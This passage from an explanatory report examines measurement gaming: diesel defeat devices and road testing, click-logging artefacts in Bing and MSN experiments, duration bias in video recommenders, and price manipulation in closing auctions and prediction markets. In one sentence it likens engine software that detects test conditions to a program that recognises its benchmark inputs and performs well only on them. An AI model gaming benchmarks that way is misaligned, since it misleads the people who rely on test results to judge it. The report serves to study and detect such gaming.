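| Car | NOx control | FTP-75 in the laboratory | On the five road routes |
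|---|---|---|---|
| A | Storage catalyst | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km, 37% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* later reported that the affected vehicles emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit.

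A faulty portable analyser could have produced such a gap, so the team checked it before and after each route with gases of known composition. They also put car B on the dynamometer and measured its exhaust with the portable and laboratory instruments at the same time. The NOx readings agreed fairly well, though the portable analyser underestimated some of the sharpest peaks, which would make road emissions look lower. The same model of analyser also found car C within the limit on most routes.

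The driving conditions do not explain the gap either. The road trips began with a warm engine, which normally emits less NOx than the cold engine at the start of the official test. Car A emitted 19 to 90% more NOx while it was cleaning its soot filter, far too little to explain emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit. Hills did have a large effect. On its long trip, car B averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

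Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions about other cars, and their measurements could not show why the emissions were so high. Regulators took more than a year to find the cause. When asked, Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and the regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the Air Resources Board that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device two weeks later. About 585,000 vehicles sold in the US, including some Porsches, had a defeat device.

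### The Cummins settlement

Cummins, one of the companies in the 1998 settlement, reached another with the US government and California in January 2024. EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement* states that the company set up software to reduce or switch off emission controls and failed to disclose other software features. The Drive's *Feds Reveal Details of Cummins’ $2B Settlement for Diesel Emissions Tampering* reports that about 630,000 Ram pickups from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices, and counts another 330,000 trucks separately.

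Cummins agreed to a penalty of $1.675 billion and more than $325 million in remedies but did not admit wrongdoing, according to CarPro's *Diesel Maker Cummins To Pay $1.675 Billion For Cheating On Emissions* (2024). The evidence against it is therefore the government's account, without the agreed facts or published firmware analysis that exist for Volkswagen.

The penalty averages about $1,700 for each of the 960,000 trucks, compared with $64 per engine in 1998, not adjusted for inflation. The chance of getting caught had also risen. The EPA found the Cummins software through tests it began after the Volkswagen scandal, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024). Even so, if the government is right, the first trucks went on sale 15 years after the earlier settlement, and the last ones several years after Volkswagen's admission.

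### On-road testing in Europe

ICCT (2015) found that US regulators repeated the manufacturers' tests for about 15% of vehicles, while European regulators ran no such confirmatory tests. But regulators needed to test under different conditions to catch Volkswagen, because its cars would have passed the same test every time.

A European working group was already preparing a road test when ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips totalling 6,400 km. Since September 2017, every new type of car has had to pass a road test before manufacturers can sell it in the EU. A portable analyser measures the exhaust during a trip of 90 to 120 minutes that combines city, country and motorway driving.

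Testing on the road defeats the devices described above. The Fiat timer would run out in the first third of the trip. The driver has to turn the steering wheel, and manufacturers can't store the trip's exact profile because it depends on traffic. A company could still try to recognize the trip from other signs, such as the weight of the analyser on the back of the car, but it would have to keep the exhaust clean through a wide range of ordinary driving.

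The rules also allow a margin, called the conformity factor, because portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones. The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. At first the road limit was 2.1 times as high, or 168 mg. The factor later fell to 1.43, and then to 1.1, or 88 mg, for types approved from September 2023. Cars like A and B would have failed even with the widest margin. But that margin let engineers design a car to emit 168 mg on the road, using up an allowance meant for instrument error.

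The limits on test conditions leave a larger gap. A trip below −7 °C or above 1,300 metres does not count, so software that relaxes the emission controls only in those conditions would not affect the result. The law still prohibits defeat devices in those conditions, but the road test can't detect them.

Volkswagen updated its cars' software in Europe to remove its original defeat device, but the update ran exhaust recirculation at full strength only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this, too, was a defeat device. It held that a manufacturer cannot justify reducing exhaust recirculation as engine protection if the reduction would be active for most of the year.

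Euro 7, a regulation adopted in 2024, applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026. It requires cars to monitor their own emissions in use. This monitoring could cover the cold and mountainous journeys that the road test leaves out, but the readings would pass through software that the manufacturer controls, so regulators would still need to check them with their own analysers.

### Repeatable and unpredictable tests

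When a test is fixed and published, manufacturers know exactly which conditions will count. Any system that can recognize those conditions, whether an engine computer or a program that identifies its benchmark inputs, can perform well under them and save effort under all others. But a small change to the laboratory test would have exposed every device whose trigger is publicly known, including one that General Motors used in the early 1990s.

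| Vehicles or engines | What triggered the higher emissions | Laboratory change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac, 1991–95 | Air conditioning switched on | Switch it on |
| Heavy-duty engines, 1998 settlement | Highway driving | Add a highway section |
| Volkswagen | Distance outside every stored profile, later also steering | Drive an unlisted cycle and turn the wheel |
| Fiat 500X | 1,600 seconds since starting | Run the test for longer |

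Regulators learned of these triggers only afterwards, and if they publish an improved test, manufacturers can adapt to that one too. Choosing the test conditions at random avoids this, because a manufacturer can't prepare for a particular cycle. As with Thompson's plan to test each evolved circuit on ten different chips, random testing works even against triggers that nobody has identified, provided that the random conditions include them.

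However, unpredictable tests are less repeatable. Car B's three laboratory runs had a standard deviation of 0.002 g/km around a mean of 0.016 g/km, or about 12%. Its long road trip had a standard deviation of 0.21 g/km around a mean of 0.26 g/km, or about 80%. Some of the spread on the road probably came from the defeat device, so a car without one might vary less.

Suppose road results have a standard deviation of 80% of their mean, trips are independent, and a regulator wants the average to exceed the limit by two standard errors. A car that emits m times the limit then needs about [1.6m / (m − 1)]² trips. Three trips are enough for a car at 15 times the limit, but a car at 1.5 times the limit needs about 23. A single laboratory run, with a standard deviation of 12%, would be enough for the second car if it emitted as much in the laboratory as on the road.

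Unpredictable tests also make results easier to dispute. A manufacturer whose car fails on an unusual route can argue that the route was unfair, and Volkswagen cited driving patterns when regulators first questioned it. A published test cycle makes that argument harder and lets buyers compare cars under the same conditions.

Regulators can keep the published cycle for setting limits and comparing cars, and add a few unannounced tests to look for large differences from its results. Technicians can do some of these on a dynamometer by running the published cycle, then changing the speeds, test length or steering angle, and comparing the two results from the same car. This keeps most of the laboratory's precision, and it would be hard to attribute a tenfold difference to traffic if it appeared after a technician turned the steering wheel.

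## Counting clicks and viewing time in search and recommendation

Microsoft runs thousands of A/B tests a year on products such as the search engine Bing and the news portal MSN, according to *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017). Each test randomly assigns some visitors to a changed version (the treatment) and others to the existing one (the control), then compares counts such as clicks per user. Many of these counts depend on messages from visitors' browsers and phones, and some of the messages never arrive. If a change helps more of them arrive, the counts can rise and make it look as if people prefer the new version, even when their behavior is the same.

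### How a click reaches the log

When somebody clicks a search result, the browser contacts the site behind the link, not the search engine. To record the click, the results page has to send a separate message called a beacon, usually a request to a logging server for a one-pixel image. Some browsers cancel a page's unfinished requests when the user leaves it, so a click can go unrecorded even though the link worked.

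A redirect avoids this problem. The link first leads to the search engine's server, which records the click and then sends the browser to the destination page. Redirects lose hardly any clicks, but the extra step delays every user. Sites typically use redirects for advertisements, where each click means a payment, and beacons for other links.

A site can also hold the user on the page until the beacon gets through. *Tracking Users' Clicks and Submits* (Kohavi, Messner and colleagues, 2010) reports that several Microsoft sites did this until March 2010, waiting up to two seconds and delaying clicks by about 400 milliseconds. Sites generally recorded more clicks with longer waits, but Internet Explorer, the most common browser at the time, needed no wait because it kept sending beacons after the user left the page.

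Newer browsers have a function called sendBeacon, which lets a message go out after the page has closed. *Beaconing in Practice* describes a developer's month-long test on a site with about two million page views, using Chrome versions 107 to 115. When people left or hid a page, 95.8% of the messages sent with sendBeacon arrived, compared with 84.9% of those sent with an older method, XMLHttpRequest. A site that switched from the older method would therefore record about 13% more of these events even if its visitors behaved as before. The test covered one site and measured page exits, so the figures for clicks may differ.

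### Bing's extra clicks

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known case of click loss distorting a test. Bing's engineers added code that, when a user clicked a search result, saved the destination in a cookie (a small file that a site keeps in the browser) before the browser could open the new page. This slowed users slightly, which normally reduces clicks, yet the log showed more clicks in the treatment group. The analysts found that the increase was false, because the delay had given the click beacons more time to reach the server.

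The paper does not give the size of the increase. It reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari readily cancelled beacons, and that Safari sometimes lost over 50% of them, while Internet Explorer tracked clicks more reliably. If clicks rise in the other browsers but not in Internet Explorer, the beacons are the likely cause.

In an invented example, users make 100,000 clicks, half of them in Internet Explorer, which loses none, and half in other browsers, which lose 10%. The log therefore contains 95,000 clicks, an overall loss of 5%. New code then delays every click. People click 1% less, but the other browsers now lose only 4% of their clicks, which reduces the overall loss to 2%.

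| Browser | True clicks before | Logged before | True clicks after | Logged after | Change in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 50,000 | 50,000 | 49,500 | 49,500 | −1.0% |
| Others | 50,000 | 45,000 | 49,500 | 47,520 | +5.6% |
| All | 100,000 | 95,000 | 99,000 | 97,020 | +2.1% |

The log shows a gain of 2.1% although people clicked less. Internet Explorer shows the true effect because its losses didn't change.

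A real delay may reduce clicks by less than this. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that a 250-millisecond delay at Bing cut the click-through rate by 0.25%. If 5% of clicks go unlogged, a delay of that size would raise the logged total if it allowed only about one in twenty of those clicks to be recorded.

The same paper describes a larger episode from 2013, when Bing moved from an outside company's content delivery network to its own, Bing Edge. Over several months, teams reported higher click-through on the home page, more use of their features and fewer searches that ended without a click. Bing then ran a test that replaced beacons with redirects, and in some browsers the share of lost clicks fell by more than 60%. The analysts concluded that better click tracking accounted for a large part of the earlier gains, though they don't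 give an exact share.

Both episodes happened in a deployed product, but neither is a clear case of measurement gaming. Analysts investigated the extra clicks in the first, and nothing suggests that Bing chose its new network for its effect on the click log.

### Selecting changes that improve the log

A team that ships every change with a significant gain would adopt the slow code in the example. Successful tests at Bing typically improve key metrics by 0.1% to 1.0%, so a false gain of 2.1% would exceed nearly all the real ones. Such gains are limited because, when 5% of clicks are missing, perfect logging can raise the count by only 5.3%, though it could double the count in a browser that loses half its clicks. The delays would stay in the product and keep reducing clicks after the false gains ran out.

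MSN adopted a change that made its link to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, open in a new tab, but the measured benefit was partly false. The MSN page stayed open, so the beacon recording the click had more time to arrive. In their 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues write that most of the apparent increase in clicks on the link was artificial in browsers other than Internet Explorer. They also report a positive long-term effect, which is plausible because people could return to the open MSN page and click something else.

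The size of the real effect is hard to determine. The 2014 paper reports that the new tab raised clicks per user on the home page by 8.9% among people who used the link, and that opening search results in new tabs raised clicks per user by 5% in a test on 12 million people. The paper says its examples were checked for common pitfalls, but it does not report click losses for these tests. Dmitriev and colleagues describe another MSN test of new tabs, in which better tracking made every click-based metric invalid. A/B tests at MSN therefore seem to have selected a useful change along with an unknown amount of measurement error.

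A ranking model that trains on the click log can make the same mistake, because a result whose click was lost looks like one the user ignored. Suppose people click an ordinary result 10% of the time they see it, and a related search (a suggested follow-up query) 9% of the time. If the log loses 15% of the clicks on ordinary results but none on related searches, the logged rates are 8.5% and 9%. The model will favour the related search even though people prefer the ordinary result.

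Better click logging could have moved related searches up the page at Bing. In one test, clicking a related search updated the current page instead of opening a new one, so more click-logging beacons reached the server, and logged clicks rose more than the total number of searches could explain. Bing also let related searches move up the page if their click-through rate beat that of the results below them. But neither paper reports that better logging changed their position.

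### Real clicks, wrong conclusions

In another Bing test, a bug gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked more on the advertisements, which looked more useful by comparison. The counts were correct, but they were the wrong proxy for search quality.

Kohavi and colleagues explain it by breaking down the monthly number of searches:

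searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a person has ten sessions a month with two searches each, for a total of 20. If the bug raises this to 2.4 searches per session, the total rises to 24, a gain of 20%. But if frustration later cuts the number of sessions to eight, the total drops to 19.2. A short test would measure only the initial gain.

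Bing therefore aims to increase sessions per user, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often. This is a better proxy, but harder to measure. Running a test longer doesn't narrow the margin of error much, because the differences between users grow as the data accumulate, so more precision requires more users.

Clicks can also be a poor proxy for sales. The 2014 paper describes a redesigned Microsoft Office page that got 64% fewer clicks per user on its purchase links. The team had counted clicks instead of purchases because the billing data were hard to connect. The new page showed the price, so fewer people clicked out of curiosity, and those who did click were much more likely to buy.

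Accidental taps on a phone have a similar effect. Suppose an advertisement next to a close button gets 30 taps per 1,000 views, 20 of them by mistake. After a designer moves it away from the button, it gets 12, two of them by mistake. Taps fall by 60%, but deliberate taps stay at ten. A program that positions advertisements to maximize click-through rate would put this one back next to the button. Redirects would not help, because they record accidental taps correctly.

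One remedy is to count a click only if the user stays away from the results for a while. In one of its metrics, Bing treats a click as successful if the user doesn't return to the results within 30 seconds. A rule like this would exclude many accidental taps, but also visits to a page that answers a question in ten seconds. It could also reward advertisers for pages that are hard to leave.

### Robots and fraudulent plays

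Outsiders can also change a count by sending automated requests. *Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) estimates that robots commonly account for 15% to 30% of page views on a large search engine or portal. Some robots are harmless, such as those that index the web for search engines, while others generate fake clicks on advertisements. One robot that identified itself as Internet Explorer 8 clicked 600,000 times in a month.

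Suppose a test has 100,000 people in each group, and each person clicks 20 times a month, or two million clicks per group. If that robot is assigned to the treatment group, it raises the group's average by 30%. The share of users who click at least once would hardly change, because the robot counts as only one user. Kohavi and colleagues recommend using such yes-or-no metrics for comparison when a company has to use a metric that robots can easily distort.

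Outsiders can also game play counts on music services. If a service pays for each play, somebody can write a program that plays their own tracks all day. Each request really reaches the server, but no person is listening, so more reliable logging can't stop it. The service needs other evidence of a human listener, such as normal breaks between sessions.

Filters that remove robot traffic can distort a test. When MSN tested a picture panel with 16 slides instead of 12, measured engagement fell. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that some people had used the new panel so much that the filter removed them as robots. After the team adjusted the filter, the same test showed a large increase in engagement. An optimizer that relied on the original score would have rejected a real improvement.

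### Watch time and video length

Short-video apps show one video after another, so clicks are a poor measure of interest. Many of these apps rank videos by predicted watch time instead. The phone can measure watch time accurately, but people tend to spend longer on longer videos, even if they don't like them more.

*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ranking at the Chinese app Kuaishou shifted towards long videos over 11 months, although the company withheld the absolute numbers. The paper attributes the shift to a feedback loop in which the program recommended long videos because they had more watch time, then trained on data that contained more views of long videos.

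Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, tested how much of a recommender's apparent skill comes from video length. Using records from the Chinese app WeChat, they compared seven trained models with a random order and with a rule that put the longest videos first. They also counted how many recommended videos people had watched for less than two seconds.

| Ranking method | Watch time of recommended videos | Views under two seconds |
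|---|---|---|
| Random order | 117.4 | 3,850 |
| Longest first | 202.9 | 3,679 |
| Trained model with the most watch time | 206.1 | 3,550 |

Sorting by length alone achieved 96% of the trained model's advantage over the random order. The trained model produced only 8% fewer very short views than the random order. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that it had learned what people wanted to see.

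The recorded watch times were accurate, but watch time is the wrong proxy if the target is viewers' interest. If the company only wants people to spend more time in the app, favouring long videos may be reasonable. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that such apps place advertisements between videos, so longer videos do not by themselves bring in more advertising revenue.

Dividing watch time by video length reverses the bias. Somebody who watches 8 seconds of a 10-second video gets a score of 80%, compared with 50% for 30 seconds of a one-minute video. Zheng and colleagues instead group videos by length to the nearest second and calculate

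watch-time gain = (watch time − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one-minute videos have an average watch time of 25 seconds and a standard deviation of 15, a 40-second view scores 1. A 9-second view also scores 1 if the average for 10-second videos is 7 seconds and the standard deviation is 2.

Zhan and colleagues use a related method to predict watch time more accurately. They divide the data into 30 groups by video length, train a model to predict where a view's watch time will rank within its group, and convert that rank back into seconds. This stops long videos from dominating the training, but they can still rank above more appealing short videos in the final ranking. For example, a short video at the 80th percentile of its group may have a predicted watch time of 9 seconds, while a one-minute video at the 50th percentile of its group has 20 seconds.

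In a 24-hour test, Kuaishou gave this method to 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. Total watch time rose by 0.746%, compared with about 0.1% for a typical improvement. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The test is good evidence that the method increases watch time, but it doesn't show that people liked the videos more.

Both methods also have trouble with videos that people watch to the end. Suppose two people finish a 30-second video, and one has seen enough while the other would happily have watched for another minute. The log gives both of them 30 seconds. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, express this as

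logged watch time = min(time the person would have watched, video length).

In two public datasets, people who watched videos to the end liked or forwarded long ones more often than short ones. The model therefore treats the watch time for a completed video as a minimum, since the person might have kept watching if the video had been longer. This is useful for many videos, but the idea of extra watch time does not always make sense, as with a five-second joke that would be worse if it were longer.

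Researchers continued to refine these predictions in 2026. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) compares its system with nine others, mainly on how well they predict the length of logged views and put pairs of views in the right order. These measures show which model best reproduces the log, but they don't show which best identifies what people like.

*DADF* (2026) reports that predictions are too high for short views and too low for long ones, even among videos of similar length, and concludes that video length does not explain all of the error. But this pattern alone is weak evidence of a flaw, because the longest views will always include many that lasted longer than anyone could have predicted. Even a well-calibrated model's predictions will be too low for those views on average.

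Other signals can show whether people are more satisfied, even when total viewing time barely changes. In a live test reported in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), a new model left total viewing time almost unchanged (−0.03%), but skips within three seconds fell by 6.2%, dislikes fell by 8.3% and shares rose by 14.6%. Likes hardly changed.

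### Faulty training logs in 2026

Two engineering papers from 2026 describe commercial recommenders that had learned from faulty logs. *Beyond Raw Engagement* reports that a monitoring system at Netflix detected a sudden drop in one title's performance while similar titles stayed steady. Engineers then found that some of the title's positive examples had been misattributed in the training data. *RecSys Factory* reports a bug at a telecom company that had silently corrupted all the training samples in the previous modelling cycle.

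Neither paper reports that the fault caused a false gain, so these are data errors rather than measurement gaming. Both papers show, however, that a recommender can train on bad records without anyone noticing right away. The Netflix fault became visible because it made a title perform worse. An error that gave a title too many positive examples might look like growing popularity, so engineers would have less reason to investigate it.

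### Checking the counts

An A/A test gives both groups the same version of a site. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 5% of these tests should show a significant difference by chance. If many more do, the system is assigning users or analysing the data incorrectly. Kohavi and colleagues call A/A tests their most useful tool for finding problems and recommend running them continuously.

A/A tests revealed that earlier experiments can affect later ones. After one 47-day experiment at Bing, the two groups continued to behave differently for about three weeks. In another experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and the affected groups had not fully recovered three months later. If the next test uses the same groups, it starts with a difference that the new feature did not cause. The solution is to randomly reassign users for every test.

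An A/A test would not have detected the false increase in Bing's clicks, because both groups would have run the same code and lost the same share of beacons. The increase appeared only when one group received the slower code.

Analysts should also check that the groups have the planned sizes. In a test meant to split ten million users equally, each group should have about five million, with a standard deviation of about 1,600. A split of 50.1% to 49.9% puts one group 10,000 users above its target, more than six standard deviations, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker warn that such a small imbalance can bias key metrics by almost 0.5%, as much as many real improvements. In the MSN picture panel test, the treatment group had fewer users than expected, a sign that the filter had removed people. But this check won't detect missing clicks if every user is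 still present.

To detect missing clicks, a company has to measure the loss in each group. One method is to number the events on each device. If the log contains events 1, 2, 4 and 5, event 3 went missing. But a gap appears only when a later event arrives, so the method can't detect a lost click if the person found what they needed and never came back. It may miss lost clicks from some of the most successful searches.

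Dmitriev and colleagues prefer to compare the device's records with the server's where possible. In a test on Skype's iPhone app, a new type of notification kept the app awake for a few extra seconds, which gave it more time to upload logs. Several call metrics changed even though the test had nothing to do with calls. Skype's servers also recorded calls, with almost no losses, so metrics based on those records remained valid.

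Analysts can correct the counts once they know what share of clicks is missing. In the earlier example, the control group logged 95,000 clicks with 5% missing, so it made 95,000 / 0.95 = 100,000. The treatment group logged 97,020 with 2% missing, so it made 97,020 / 0.98 = 99,000. The correction replaces a false increase of 2.1% with the true decrease of 1%. It works only if the missing share is measured separately for each group, because using the same figure for both would preserve the false increase.

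Server records can be wrong too. In one MSN test, a new version of the search box appeared to greatly increase the number of searches sent to Bing, but the code was issuing two searches each time a user chose a suggestion, and the browser dropped one of them. Redirects also record clicks from some robots that follow links but do not run the code that sends beacons. One Microsoft test tracked advertisements with redirects in the control group and browser code in the treatment group, so the two groups' click rates could not be compared fairly.

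To rule out luck, Bing reruns tests in which a key metric improves, and in one case a significant gain disappeared when the team repeated the test with twice as many users. The 2014 paper gives a formula for the probability that a significant gain is real:

probability = 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)],

where p is the share of ideas that really work, 0.8 is the chance of detecting one that does, and 0.05 is the chance of a false alarm. If a third of ideas work, 89% of significant gains are real. For breakthroughs, which occur perhaps once in 500 tests, the figure is only 3.1%. This formula covers only chance. Like the evolved radios, Bing's false clicks would have passed every retest.

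Kohavi and colleagues therefore treat unusually good results as a reason to look for a bug. Their example is a 2% rise in sessions per user, a metric whose results typically vary by only about 0.25%. This rule is sensible for large errors, but a false gain of 0.3% from better click tracking would look like an ordinary success. To catch it, the company would have to measure click loss in every test.

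## Setting the price by which trading is judged or paid

Investment funds calculate their performance from closing prices, lenders value collateral with price feeds, and some contracts pay out according to an asset's price at a set time. In each case the price serves as a measurement, but people who gain from a higher or lower price can also trade the asset, and their trades help set that price.

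### How a price differs from a thermometer reading

Suppose a fund holds one million shares of a small company at $10 each. In the last minute of the quarter, its manager buys 5,000 more and pushes the closing price to $10.10. The fund's reported value rises by $100,000, while the manager overpays by at most $500 for the new shares. The price may fall back the next morning, but the gain stays in the quarterly report.

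Averages have a similar weakness when they include the trades being judged. Investors often compare a broker's purchases with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by size. If a broker buys 40,000 shares at an average of $10.10 while everyone else trades 60,000 at $10.00, the VWAP is $10.04. The broker seems to have overpaid by 6 cents a share, although the other buyers paid 10 cents less. A broker that makes every purchase in the period matches the VWAP exactly, however much it pays.

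Like sensor readings, these prices stand for something else, roughly what the market as a whole would pay for the asset, and they are measured through exchanges, auctions, feeds and formulas. But a purchase that raises the closing price changes the actual price, while a thermometer that reads 2 °F low doesn't change the water's temperature. Anyone else who buys in those seconds also pays the higher price, and the exchange records it correctly.

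Such a purchase is therefore measurement gaming if the contract is a bet on what bitcoin is worth at noon, because a six-second push in the price is then a measurement error. If the contract is instead a bet on the last recorded trade, the trader has changed the target quantity. Contracts tend to use the recorded price because settlement requires a definite number, but most buyers presumably want to bet on the asset.

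An independent check is also harder to find than for a thermometer, which can be compared with a second one in the same pipe. When someone pushes the price on one exchange, traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges quickly move the price on the others too, so comparing exchanges often doesn't reveal the push. It is more useful to check whether the price later falls back. A rise caused by someone who wanted a higher reading tends to reverse, while a rise on real news tends to last. Any single price can fall for other reasons, so this works as a statistical test over many cases.

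### Athena's trades in the last two seconds

On 16 October 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, one whose programs place many orders within fractions of a second. According to the SEC's (2014) summary of the order, Athena Capital Research of New York used a program code-named Gravy from June to December 2009 to make a large number of rapid trades in the final two seconds of almost every trading day. These trades moved the closing prices of thousands of stocks on the Nasdaq exchange.

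Nasdaq sets its closing prices in an auction that matches the orders traders have placed for the close. The buy and sell orders often cover different numbers of shares, and other traders can offer to fill the gap. The auction price follows the last trades in the ordinary market, according to the law firm White & Case's account of the order.

Athena would commit to fill the gap, for instance by selling shares in the auction, and then buy the same stock in the ordinary market. Athena kept trading until 3:59:59.99 and aimed to end the day without a position, according to the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law. In a hypothetical example, Athena promises to sell 10,000 shares at the closing price. In the last two seconds, it buys 10,000 shares at an average of $20.03, which raises the price from $20.00 to $20.06. If the auction settles at $20.06, Athena gains 3 cents a share, or $300,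 and everyone who buys in the auction pays 6 cents a share more than the price two seconds earlier.

Athena was a fairly small firm, but its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. Other programs, called Collars, gave Athena's auction orders priority over other firms' orders, and eventually more than 98% of Athena's were at least partly filled. When Gravy bought shares, Athena could therefore rely on selling them in the auction.

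Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's evidence. The evidence included internal emails in which the firm called its effect on prices "owning the game". People designed the strategy, and their program, Gravy, carried it out in a real market. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that Gravy learned it by itself.

### Mango Markets and the value of collateral

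Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform where code, rather than staff, approved loans. Users could borrow against their holdings, including unrealized gains on contracts that followed the price of the platform's own token, MNGO. The code took that price from a feed that collected it from other trading platforms.

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg built up a large position in these contracts and then bought MNGO on the other platforms. This pushed up the feed, which made his position appear to be worth far more, and he borrowed about $110 million against it. Suppose, for example, that a contract gives its holder the gain on 100 million tokens. If the feed rises from 4 to 50 cents, the contract shows a profit of $46 million. If the platform lends half of that, the borrower receives $23 million and still has it after the token's price collapses.

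The price only had to stay high until the loans went out. Mango's code correctly followed a feed that accurately reported recent trades, but the lenders needed to know how much they could get for the collateral if they had to sell it. A limit on how quickly collateral could gain value would have reduced the damage, but it would also have meant smaller loans to users whose holdings had really risen in value.

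A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation, but on 23 May 2025 a federal judge in New York overturned the verdict. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not tied the trading closely enough to New York and had not proved a false statement, which the wire fraud charge required. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the government could still retry him on those two charges.

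The ruling did not establish that moving a price feed is lawful. Eisenberg had argued that he only did what the platform's code allowed. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court did not find this relevant to his trades on other platforms, and judged those by their effect on the broader market. In the latest reported step, prosecutors appealed the acquittal in early 2026, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

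### The five-minute Bitcoin contracts

The most detailed evidence on this kind of gaming comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. On 12 February 2026, it launched a contract on whether bitcoin's price would be at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a study from Stanford and Singapore Management University, examines who profits from gaming these contracts and how.

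The price came from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Several firms each compute a volume-weighted average across the exchanges they cover, independent operators take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. This protects the feed against a broken system at one exchange, but less so against someone pushing the price on Binance, the largest exchange, because traders keep the exchanges' prices within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. Until August 2026, the contract compared a single reading at the start with one at the end.

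Suppose bitcoin trades near $100,000 and is $5 below its starting price ten seconds before the end. A trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts bought at 45 cents each. The trader buys 17 coins for $1.7 million, which lifts the price above the starting level, and the contracts pay $10,000, a profit of $5,500. If the trader then sells the coins at an average loss of $50 each, moving the price has cost $850 plus trading fees.

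Dai and colleagues had an unusually complete record, because a public blockchain shows every Polymarket trade and the wallet, or account, behind it. Their main sample covers more than 60 million trades in 16,073 five-minute periods up to 8 April 2026. They looked for the pushes in Binance trades since July 2025. Binance is an imperfect substitute for the feed, because its price ended on the same side of the starting level as the official result only about 85% of the time.

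After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period grew by 50%, relative to the rest of the period and to the months before any such contracts existed. In about 6% of periods, the outcome was still undecided ten seconds before the end, with the contract trading between 40 and 60 cents. The final imbalance in these periods was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the last price movement in the undecided periods reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. No such reversal occurred before the launch.

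The researchers then labelled the tenth of periods with the most lopsided final trading as manipulated. Their measure divides the imbalance in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the same period, so it doesn't depend on the contract's price or outcome. The cutoff was 16, and the median period scored about 0.9. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the final trades on Binance favoured it.

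| Chance the market gave the favourite | Underdog won after a push in its favour | Underdog won in normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

These figures show that late trading often decided the outcome, but not why people traded. Real news in the last ten seconds would also produce lopsided trading and make the favourite lose. The reversals are better evidence of manipulation, although most of the final price movement did not reverse within ten seconds, so some of it was probably genuine. The timing also fits manipulation, since 44% of the manipulated periods fell on weekends, compared with 27% of normal ones, and they were more common overnight, when the same money moves the price further.

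Market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell contracts, might trade bitcoin near the end to hedge rather than to move its price. If they have sold many "up" contracts, they can buy bitcoin to offset a possible loss. Such hedging could strengthen a push that had already brought the price near the starting level, but it does not explain how the push began. When one side is over 90% likely to win, a small change in bitcoin's price hardly changes the contract's value, so market makers have little to offset. Yet pushes still reversed a third of those outcomes. Market makers' exposure also built up gradually, whereas about $1.7 million of bitcoin trading arrived in a burst in the last ten seconds.

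Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million in profits over roughly two months to 821 wallets, about one in 300. These wallets almost broke even in normal periods. In the manipulated periods, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

The $8.2 million is less certain than the outcomes in the table. A wallet counted as a manipulator's if it had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Some lucky traders would meet that test and inflate the total, while a manipulator who spread small profits over many wallets would be missed. The total is also before fees.

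### Why a longer contract is harder to push

Dai and colleagues suggest making the contracts longer or settling them on an average price. Their mathematical model shows why length helps. Before the final push, n ordinary orders arrive. Each comes from a trader who knows whether the asset will rise or fall with probability π, and otherwise from somebody who buys or sells at random. When n is even, a push can change the result only if the earlier buys and sells exactly balance, which has the probability

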